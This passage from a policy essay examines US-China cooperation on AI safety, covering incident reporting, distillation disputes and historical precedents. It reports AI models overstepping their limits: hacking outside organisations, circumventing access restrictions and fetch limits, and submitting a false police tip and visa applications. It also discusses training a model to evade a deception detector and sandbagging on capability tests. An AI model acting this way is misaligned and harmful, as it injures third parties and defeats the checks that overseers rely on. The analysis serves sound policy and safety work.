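Suppose American researchers find a reliable way to tell when a model is lying. They might record the model's internal activity when it answers honestly and when it lies, then train a small program to tell the two patterns apart. Chinese developers could use the program to catch a model hiding its intentions from its operators, which would make both countries safer if it worked.

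The method might help engineers design more efficient models, as other interpretability research has. It could also make Chinese commanders more willing to trust AI with military tasks. The researchers could limit what they revealed about American models by demonstrating the method on an open-weight model that both sides already have.

The hardest risk to manage is misuse of the detector. A developer who has a copy can train a model against it until it no longer catches the model's lies. A company could do this by accident if it used the detector to reward "honest" answers during training. A hostile government could do it deliberately and then release the model to foreign users. The Americans might therefore share the general method but keep some of their detectors private, so that they could still check a model that had learned to fool the shared ones.

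The value of this cooperation depends mainly on how much the two governments fear losing control of AI. A government should accept some risk of helping Chinese developers if it thinks a deceptive Chinese model could cause a catastrophe abroad, but it will probably refuse if its main fear is a stronger Chinese military.

#### A biological-weapons test set

A developer can ask its model about the difficult steps in making a biological weapon to test whether it might help a terrorist. If the model answers well, the developer can strengthen its safeguards or restrict access. Both governments want to prevent such an attack, so a shared set of questions seems like a good way to start cooperating.

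But a good set of questions is also dangerous, because it shows which steps government specialists consider hardest, and correct answers would help someone carry them out. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a precise test of a dangerous ability can also guide a developer who wants to build a model with that ability. A dishonest developer could also train its model to fail the questions it had seen while leaving the rest of the model's knowledge intact.

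Each country could instead write its own questions and compare methods with the other. The two sides could discuss how many experts should check an answer, how to allow for information that anyone can find online, and what score should lead a developer to restrict a model. Alternatively, a secure system could run one side's model on the other side's questions without showing them to the model's developer. Bucknall and colleagues describe early demonstrations of systems that keep test data private, though governments would want much stronger proof before trusting one with secrets about biological weapons.

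### Distillation and access to models

Some joint tests would require one country's experts to use the other country's models, which has become much more sensitive because of distillation. To distil a strong model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. If the answers include the strong model's reasoning, the weaker model can learn to imitate that too.

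OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling their models in early 2026, and the White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that the abilities gained this way might not last as American companies got better at detecting and blocking distillation.

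In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a much more detailed accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had sent American models millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and had collected billions of tokens (words and fragments of words) of output. They alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also described a grey market of "transfer stations", intermediaries that help Chinese users get round American companies' regional restrictions.

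Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It accused Washington of trying to preserve a monopoly on computing power and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In the same statement, it offered the United States professional discussions about AI. The foreign ministry also rejected the allegations, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026).

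The two governments disagree more about whether distillation is theft than about whether it happens. The American agencies accept it as a legitimate research technique, but object to the scale, the evasion of restrictions and the breach of companies' terms of use. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train models on the outputs of American models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

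American chip controls make other ways to improve their models more valuable to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually makes a major release every six months but expects it would need 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing. A company in that position would have a strong incentive to learn from an American model, even one it had received for a safety test.

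American companies are also becoming more suspicious of unusual users. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes new safeguards at Anthropic, including one that stops users from altering earlier parts of a conversation to extract a model's reasoning. The security agencies advise companies to go further and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers.

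That advice could ruin an honest safety test. A Chinese laboratory checking an American model for dangerous knowledge would send it many strange questions in a short time, as would someone trying to distill the model. If the company responded with altered answers, the laboratory might report that a dangerous model was safe, or that a safe one was dangerous, and never learn of the mistake. Serious testing would need an agreement that gives named testers access.

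A company could limit how much testers can copy by capping the number of questions they ask. A test of a few thousand questions produces far less training data than the millions of requests in the American accusations. Hiding the model's reasoning would help more, but testers looking for deception may need to read it. The company could also run the questions itself and send back the results, but the testers would then have to trust its report. Bucknall and colleagues include research on audits that outsiders can verify among their areas for cooperation, and such audits might eventually ease this problem.

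The United States also has less to gain from exchanging access to models, since its experts can already test published Chinese models. An equal exchange would therefore mostly benefit China, unless it also covered private Chinese models or gave the United States something else in return.

### What a rival can already read

Worries about sharing safety research are easy to exaggerate because much of it is already public. A conversation adds risk only to the extent that it tells the other side something new. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, is described in published papers and used by developers in both countries, so an American scientist who explains the basic method to a Chinese colleague is not giving away a secret.

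RAND considers a related objection, that skilled Chinese researchers will eventually discover most of what American researchers know, so secrecy only delays them. RAND accepts that this is partly true but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. Chinese developers are only some months behind, so an insight that saved them a few months could remove much of the American lead.

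That reply is stronger for unpublished discoveries than for published ones, and it depends on the discovery adding capability. Withholding a method that only makes models harder to jailbreak would do little to preserve the American lead, and it would leave Chinese models easier for criminals to misuse. But if interpretability research led to a more efficient design, withholding that design would protect the lead with little loss of safety.

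Published papers also leave out some of the tacit knowledge that Ding emphasises. A paper may describe a way to monitor a model without explaining how engineers made it work on a very large one, how often it failed or which warnings they learned to ignore. These omissions give the publishing country some protection by making the method harder to copy. But if the method is meant to prevent a loss of control, the missing details may be the ones the rival most needs. An American company might then have good reason to send an engineer to explain how to keep the monitoring working, while refusing to discuss how it trained the model.

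## Can governments make commitments about AI that private firms build?

When President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in 1962, his government owned the weapons. Frontier AI models belong to companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. If either government promised the other that every frontier model built in its country would have a certain safeguard, it would be making a promise about property it does not own. If it cannot make its companies comply, the other government has little reason to give anything up in return.

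### Private companies in the Cold War

American companies did much of the work on Cold War weapons. Boeing built Minuteman missiles, a subsidiary of AT&T ran the Sandia laboratory that developed the locks, and DuPont built and operated reactors that made plutonium for bombs. But the government paid for the work, owned the bombs and decided who else could buy the missiles. In the Soviet Union, ministries ran the weapons factories. So to comply with a limit on missiles, each government mainly had to change its own orders.

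AI developers get most of their money from investors and civilian customers, and they choose what to build next. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba became known for online shopping. Governments therefore face four problems that hardly arose with missiles. They may not know what their companies have built, they may lack the legal power to control it, the companies may lobby against an agreement, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

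### What companies know and governments don't

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, Anthropic checked whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three such incidents, the earliest from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The company didn't know about the April incident until this review, so the American government could hardly have warned anyone about it.

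Governments can also struggle to get answers after an incident becomes public. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, repeated questions the company had not answered: whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, whether anyone had kept logs of it, and whose job it was to review them. A Chinese official who received an American incident report would probably ask the same questions.

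Beijing knows more about the models that Chinese companies offer to the public. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launching most public chatbots, and more than 300 services had registered by early 2025. But the assessments mainly cover what a chatbot says, especially about politics. The rules also exempt models that companies develop but don't offer to the public. Several of the American incidents in 2026 happened during internal testing, which these Chinese rules would not have covered.

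A government can reduce this ignorance without taking over the companies by requiring them to report incidents and to let government experts test models before release. Washington and Beijing could each do this without the other's consent, and each would need to do it before making a credible promise about its own industry.

### What Washington can order

On 12 June 2026, the American government showed how much power it has over a privately built model. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's non-citizen employees. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. and disabled both models for everyone that night. The company disagreed with the decision and said officials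 had given it no specific details of their concern in writing.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department withdrew it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. The order shows that Washington can take a closed model off the market within hours under existing law. But export controls govern who receives a technology, so they would be an awkward way to tell a company how to train a model or how to keep one from escaping during a test.

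Anthropic has also refused a government demand. The Pentagon wanted contracts that let it use AI models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic sought exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in March the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk". Kahn reports that Anthropic challenged the label in court. The government could punish Anthropic but couldn't simply order the company to accept the contract. Companies could also resist a promise the United States made to China, and whether the country kept that promise might depend on a judge's ruling.

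American safety rules are weaker than the June order suggests. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report the most serious incidents to a state office. At the federal level, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. (The Trump administration now calls advanced AI "super intelligence".) Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, all of them voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

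Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. Until the accord has that force, Washington can promise Beijing that it will block a particular release, but it has less basis for promising that American laboratories will follow a particular safety practice.

### What Beijing can order

Chinese officials can put more pressure on companies than American officials can, with less risk of losing in court. In August 2025 they discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, which Washington had just allowed back on sale. In September they reportedly told the largest companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip. Chinese developers were short of computing power and wanted the chips, so this was a sacrifice for a national goal.

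Reporting rules are also stricter. Under measures in force since November 2025, operators of important computer networks must report a serious cybersecurity incident within an hour, and most other operators must do so within four hours. These rules were written for breaches and network failures, so they might not cover a model that misbehaved in a laboratory without disrupting a network.

Beijing doesn't always get what it wants, however. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a new model on Huawei chips in 2025 after officials encouraged it to, but went back to Nvidia chips for training because of technical problems. Companies can also influence the rules. A draft of the 2023 regulations would have made developers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. After companies and scholars objected, the final version required only that developers take effective measures to improve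 the data.

Chinese officials also want AI to raise economic growth and reduce the country's dependence on American technology. A safety agreement that slowed DeepSeek or Alibaba would work against those goals, even if neither company dared to complain. Beijing's greater power over companies makes it easier for China to carry out an agreement, but doesn't give Chinese leaders any more reason to enter one.

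### Bargaining with a rival and with companies at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988), the standard account of how domestic interests affect diplomacy, compares a negotiator to someone playing at two boards at once. At Level I, the negotiator bargains with foreign governments. At Level II, people at home decide whether to accept the result. Putnam calls this decision "ratification", but it doesn't require a vote. For example, ratification fails if a government promises lenders that it will cut spending and its trade unions refuse to cooperate.

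A country's "win-set" is the set of agreements that would win approval at home, and a deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap. Suppose the two governments are discussing how much an incident report must reveal, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 100 (everything, including how the developer trained the model). If Americans would accept anything up to 40 and the Chinese would insist on at least 25, any figure from 25 to 40 would work. If American companies then persuade Congress to accept no more than 20, the win-sets no longer overlap.

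Lobbying can also help a negotiator. If the companies push the American limit down only to 30, a deal is still possible anywhere between 25 and 30. The American negotiator can truthfully say that anything above 30 would fail at home. A Chinese negotiator would be less convincing making the same claim, because most foreigners assume that Beijing can overrule its companies.

This assumption could also cause trouble after an agreement. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break its word, from involuntary defection, in which it can't deliver what it promised. President Nixon's government agreed in 1972 to lower tariffs on Soviet goods, but Congress made the lower tariffs depend on the right of Soviet Jews and others to emigrate. Moscow rejected the terms in January 1975, and the trade agreement collapsed. If a Chinese company broke an AI agreement without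 Beijing's knowledge, Washington might not believe that the breach was involuntary. Putnam adds that a dishonest government could use its companies as an excuse.

At least three domestic groups affect what the United States can commit to. The first is the AI companies. At the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, asked governments for shared rules, including a way to report incidents. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that not every American technology company agrees with them, and names Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as a dissenter. The extensive testing Amodei and Altman favour would also suit large companies that can afford it. The second group is Trump and his advisers, who don't all want the same thing. Trump said on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI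 "exactly where it is", although Treasury secretary Bessent had already proposed that the two governments notify each other of incidents. The third is Congress, which matters most for a formal treaty because that needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A modest arrangement such as the incident channel can avoid that vote, but the companies can still make it fail by withholding information.

Putnam's framework also applies to China, since ratification doesn't require democracy. He cites Japan in 1930, where the armed forces had a special role in approving a treaty that limited navies. In China, the internet regulator, the ministries that promote industry and the security services could each obstruct an AI agreement. The security services might object to telling Washington about a failure at a leading company, and local governments might protect developers that bring them jobs and investment.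 Outsiders can't see this bargaining well enough to know who usually wins.

Companies can sometimes help governments reach an agreement. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, the United States, West Germany and Japan each made an economic promise that was controversial at home. Putnam found that the deal worked because a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. Companies that want common incident rules could provide similar support in Washington. An agreement on the pace of AI development would have fewer such allies, although Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

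### Models that nobody can recall

The June order against Anthropic worked quickly because the company had kept Fable 5's weights private. If Beijing gave the same order about an open-weight model, the developer could delete its own copy and stop offering the model online, but people around the world would still have the copies they had downloaded. No law would help much, because the owners of those copies may be anonymous and live in countries that take orders from neither government.

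Beijing's control over its companies is less useful than it seems, because Chinese developers publish the weights of most of their models. If the two governments agreed on a safeguard, they would have to make developers add it before releasing a model, and even then users could remove it. Kahn quotes a security researcher who recalls that US export controls on encryption software in the 1990s also generally failed.

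Requiring tests before publication would be a smaller change than banning open models. Open models also help people defend themselves. Clément Delangue, who runs the AI platform Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when OpenAI's models hacked his company, his team first tried to use closed American models. Those models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. An agreement could hold back only the few models that gave substantial help with, for example, biological weapons, and let developers keep publishing the rest.

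### Following one incident report

These problems combine in the incident channel that Washington proposed to Beijing in September. A report would normally start with a company, which would tell its own government, and that government would then tell the other. Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026 show how long the early steps can take.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to escape limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the effects were minimal and the behaviour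 much less severe than the hacking incidents it had reported earlier.

One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model submitted a form on 18 July suggesting it might know something about a killing. The website's records listed the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

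*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports a second case, in which a model submitted 20 US visa applications through a public form. The State Department said it had processed none of them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | A model submits one visa application |
| 18 July | A model submits the false tip in Philadelphia |
| August | A model submits 19 more visa applications |
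| Late September | Anthropic discovers the incidents |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police |
| 8 October | Anthropic tells the State Department |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its account |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. The delay was actually 81 days, from 18 July to 7 October, the notification date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic was unaware of the problem for most of that time, and told the police within about two weeks of finding it. Better monitoring could therefore have shortened the delay by more than two months, while a stricter reporting deadline would have shortened it by days.

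California's law illustrates the same limit. It gives companies 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and those 15 days would not have begun until late September. The false tip probably wouldn't have counted anyway, since the law is aimed at deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. After the disclosure, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that reporting was "not optional" for any AI company. Curi and colleagues note that the task force did not explain how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be.

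Suppose one of the forms had belonged to a Chinese ministry, which could happen with randomly chosen pages. US officials would have learned of it in October at the earliest and would then have had to decide whether to tell Beijing. The Chinese officials who took the message would have had to find the right ministry and persuade it that the false application was an accident. If each of four steps (noticing the incident, telling Washington, telling Beijing and reaching the right office) worked four times in five, only 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, of incident reports would reach the right office.

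The 1963 hotline had fewer steps because it joined two governments that commanded their own missiles and would normally hear about an accident from their own officers. AI incidents begin with companies, which may want to protect their reputation, methods or customers. Anthropic did not name most of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A foreign government would need the names to protect its own networks, but might also use them to attack its rival's.

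A report from China would face different obstacles. A Chinese developer might tell its government sooner, but Beijing could then keep the matter secret. Anthropic published its own account, so Chinese officials could read about the incidents without a channel between the two governments. If someone altered an open-weight model and ran it on a private server, its developer would probably never see what it did, and neither government could expect a report.

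The models in these cases also did little to make detection harder. In its review of the earlier hacking incidents, Anthropic found that Claude had never tried to hide evidence of its actions. A model that hid evidence could delay detection much longer.

### How DuPont came to support limits on CFCs

Governments acted to protect the ozone layer even though private firms made the chemicals that damaged it. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. DuPont, which had made plutonium for the American government, was the largest producer, with about a quarter of the world market. It opposed regulation for years and wound down most of its research on substitutes around 1981, when new American rules began to look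 unlikely.

British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. The Soviet Union joined after negotiators let it count the output of factories already included in its five-year plan. In March 1988, when scientists confirmed that ozone was declining over populated areas too, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

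DuPont changed its mind in large part because of its commercial position. It believed it could produce substitutes within about five years, but they would cost more than CFCs, so customers had no reason to buy them until regulation restricted CFCs. DuPont also expected the United States to act alone if there was no treaty, which would have left European producers free to sell CFCs elsewhere. A treaty would put every large producer under the same limits. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, so a company could not gain much by moving its factories there.

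The protocol therefore shows that governments can make and keep promises about a privately owned technology. State ownership did not guarantee compliance. Russia, which inherited the Soviet Union's obligations, missed the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. Its factories stopped making CFCs only in 2000, and foreign donors paid part of the cost. Private ownership of AI does not by itself defeat the argument from precedent, which depends on whether governments can give AI companies reasons like the ones DuPont had.

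### Do AI companies have the same reasons to accept limits?

Of DuPont's reasons for supporting the protocol, the easiest to reproduce in AI is that competitors would face the same rules. An American developer that delays a model for safety testing could lose customers to a competitor at home or in China. If rules applied to all of them, each could take more time without falling behind. But officials could check compliance with the protocol largely through figures on chemical production and trade. They would have much more trouble confirming that a laboratory had tested a model properly or kept to a limit on training.

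Control over chips could partly serve the purpose of trade rules. If the United States and China agreed on a safety standard, they could deny advanced chips, cloud computing or access to their markets to companies elsewhere that ignored it. Such rules would do less to make the two leading countries keep their own agreement. Washington already withholds its best chips from China, so it has less left to withhold as a threat. It could offer to relax those controls. Roytburg describes this as one of President Xi's main requests at the September summit, but many American officials see the controls as the basis of their country's lead.

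The comparison with CFCs is weakest on substitutes. Refrigerator buyers did not care which chemical did the cooling. A bank that uses AI to answer letters may be just as happy with a safer, slightly less capable model, and developers could compete to supply one. But a company trying to build the world's most capable model has no substitute for building it. CFCs also brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, while frontier models are almost the whole business of OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot. Google and Alibaba have other sources of income, though both treat AI as central to their future.

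The superpowers were also not competing over CFCs. American officials had little reason to fear that Soviet use of CFCs would threaten national security, so it mattered far less which side gained more than it does with AI. The Montreal Protocol is a good precedent for agreeing on tests, reports and safeguards that every developer can afford, but a much weaker one for limiting how capable the best models may become.

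Open-weight AI models are also harder to phase out than CFCs were. The protocol left existing refrigerators alone, and they leaked or wore out over the following decades. Copies of an open-weight model don't wear out, and anyone can easily make more of them. Acting late is therefore a more serious mistake with the most dangerous open models than it was with CFCs.

### What companies have promised, and what they have done

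AI companies have already accepted some limits voluntarily. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and one Chinese developer, Zhipu (now Z.ai). Others joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and what level it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

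By the end of 2025, about a dozen companies had published such frameworks. Most of the leading American developers had done so, some of them after the February 2025 deadline, but Zhipu had not. Publication is the easiest promise to check. It is harder to judge whether a company obeys its framework, because the company chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and interprets the results. Companies also argue about what they promised. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 several weeks before a detailed safety report on it. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments.

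In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed similar commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China, a body with close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support safety research. They did not promise to hold back a model that proved too dangerous.

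There is little public evidence of compliance in China. DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in September 2025, eight months after releasing the weights. That is late, because released weights cannot be withdrawn. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded seven developers on safety. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while DeepSeek and Zhipu failed. The grades relied heavily on what companies had made public, so Chinese developers may have done more testing than they received credit for.

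The record of 2026 is mixed as well. Casar's letter notes that OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while checking its safeguards, at a real cost to the company. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Slowing down after an accident shows that voluntary restraint is possible, but a government negotiating with a rival would want more assurance that a company would show restraint before an accident and maintain it when a competitor was about to overtake.

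### Could the companies deal with each other directly?

Bucknall and colleagues point out that companies in rival countries often cooperate for commercial reasons, such as keeping a shared supply chain running or making their products work together. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, long before the two governments discussed AI at a summit. Developers could build on this kind of cooperation to improve safety by exchanging emergency contacts, agreeing on a format for incident reports and warning each other about new ways of defeating safeguards.

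A direct warning would also skip several steps of the incident channel. If an American model attacked Alibaba's servers, the model's developer could call Alibaba's security team the same day, much as Anthropic notified the agencies whose websites its models had misused. Alibaba could then start repairs while diplomats were still deciding what to tell each other.

One precedent is discouraging, however. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used worldwide. He reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. China's industry ministry then suspended a security partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. Chinese companies have probably learned to inform their government first, and perhaps to wait for permission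 before warning foreigners.

American companies have their own reasons to hesitate before sending incident warnings to Chinese developers. The United States put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025, which restricts the technology that American companies can send it. The dispute over distillation has made American companies more suspicious of Chinese developers, and Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese ownership from using its models. Washington could reduce the legal risk by stating plainly that American companies may send these warnings, and Beijing could promise not to punish Chinese companies that warn American ones.

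Direct dealings between companies would be much less useful for restraining AI development. An agreement between competitors to delay new models could break American antitrust law, which restricts agreements that limit competition. No company could inspect a rival's laboratory without the rival's consent, or punish it for secretly continuing to train models. Even if OpenAI and DeepSeek wanted to slow down together, they would need their governments to permit and enforce the agreement.

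## Can rivals cooperate on a danger whose size is disputed?

In 1988, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs after scientists had measured thinning ozone over populated areas. Nobody can yet measure the gravest dangers from AI in a comparable way, so governments considering limits on AI have to rely partly on forecasts, and the forecasters disagree widely.

### Three kinds of doubt

People can disagree about whether a harm will occur, how large it would be, or where the point of no return lies. Smallpox left little doubt about any of these. Governments reported about 130,000 cases to the WHO in 1967, when the true number was probably between 10 and 15 million, but everyone could see that the disease was killing people. There was also no point of no return, because a vaccination campaign that started late could still succeed, although more people died in the meantime.

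Some AI harms are visible in the same way. Criminals already use AI to commit fraud and break into computers, and their victims can report it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the evidence on cybersecurity as robust. For dangers that depend on future systems, it relies on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Biological weapons fall in between. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models as a precaution, because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon.

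Loss of control involves all three doubts. According to the report, it would require an AI system capable of undermining human control, a tendency to use that capability harmfully, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. Small disagreements about each condition can compound into a large one. Suppose a worried expert puts the chances of the three conditions at 80, 50 and 50 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones hold. The overall risk is then 20 per cent. A sceptic who says 40, 20 and 25 per cent arrives at 2 per cent, a tenfold difference even though their estimates for any one condition differ by a factor of 2.5 at most.

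Experts also disagree about how severe the damage could be, and some think it could extend to human extinction. They don't agree on which combination of abilities would let a system permanently escape control, so no government knows how close its companies are to building one that could.

### An experiment with a hidden threshold

Doubt about where the point of no return lies may harm cooperation the most. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played a game for real money in groups of ten.

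Each student had €11 to spend on up to 20 chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip anyone bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. The students also held €20 that they couldn't spend, so nobody could owe money at the end. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged to buy a number of chips, but neither was binding.

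If everyone bought 15 chips, each student spent €6, received €7.50 and finished with €12.50. If nobody bought any, each finished €4 down. A student who cheated by buying nothing while the others bought 15 each would have saved €6 but pushed the group's total below 150 chips and lost €15.

Barrett and Dannenberg then varied what the students knew. In some groups the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, and in others the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. A computerised wheel picked the number after everyone had bought their chips.

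| What the students knew | Average target proposed | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of loss and threshold | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Size of loss only | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Not knowing the size of the loss made no significant difference, but not knowing the threshold ruined cooperation, even though those students proposed higher targets. About four in five of them bought fewer chips than they had pledged, while 98 per cent of the students who knew the threshold bought at least as many as they had pledged.

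The reason is that hiding the threshold turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. With the threshold hidden, each chip between 100 and 200 lowered the risk of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each student. The ordinary payment of €0.05 brought that to €0.20. The chip was therefore worth €2 to the group, but the student who contributed it paid €1 and got back only €0.20.

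Cooperation can recover even if some uncertainty remains. With these payoffs, a student should be willing to buy the last expensive chip if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg confirmed that groups behave very differently on either side of such a dividing line. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face only gradual harm.

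In the 2012 experiment, missing the threshold always cost the students money. An earlier experiment, run by the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues in 2008, tested doubt about whether a disaster would happen at all. Students in groups of six received €40 each and were told to invest €120 between them over ten rounds. If a group fell short, its members had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing whatever they had kept. Half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one in ten did at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent. At the lowest risk, the students were right not to pay their fair share of €20, because their expected loss was at most €4.

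### From students to superpowers

Cooperation is easier for two countries than for ten students in some respects and harder in others. Each student received only a tenth of what a chip was worth to the group. If two countries share a benefit equally, each gets half, so each has more reason to act even if the other does little. Governments can also negotiate for years and respond when the other side breaks a promise, whereas the students bought their chips once and anonymously.

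But the students gained no power over one another by withholding contributions, whereas a country that keeps developing AI while its rival stops might gain power over that rival. The students also knew that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely, and nobody can give Washington or Beijing such a range for loss of control. In a later experiment, players cooperated least when they knew neither the threshold nor the probabilities, although early signals from some players that they would contribute helped.

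The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how likely an AI agreement is, but it shows a weakness in one kind of agreement. Barrett explains in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when countries know where a catastrophe begins, "nature herself enforces an agreement" to avoid it, because a country that cheats brings the disaster on itself. AI negotiators could agree on a red line, such as a limit on training compute or a ban on models that can copy themselves to other computers. But if neither government believes that disaster starts just past the line, fear won't stop either from crossing it a little, so they would need inspections and penalties instead.

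Barrett and Dannenberg suggest designing treaties so that countries have other reasons to comply. They cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol and the agreement that limited oil pollution from tankers by setting a technical standard. Each country gained more from adopting that standard as others adopted it. A common format for AI incident reports could work the same way, since a report is more useful when every recipient can read it. An agreement to slow AI development could not work this way, because a country may gain more from racing ahead when others slow down.

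### What experts believed in late 2026

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3 per cent for extinction caused by AI by 2100, while "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events, gave 0.38 per cent. The two groups' estimates barely converged after months of exchanging arguments.

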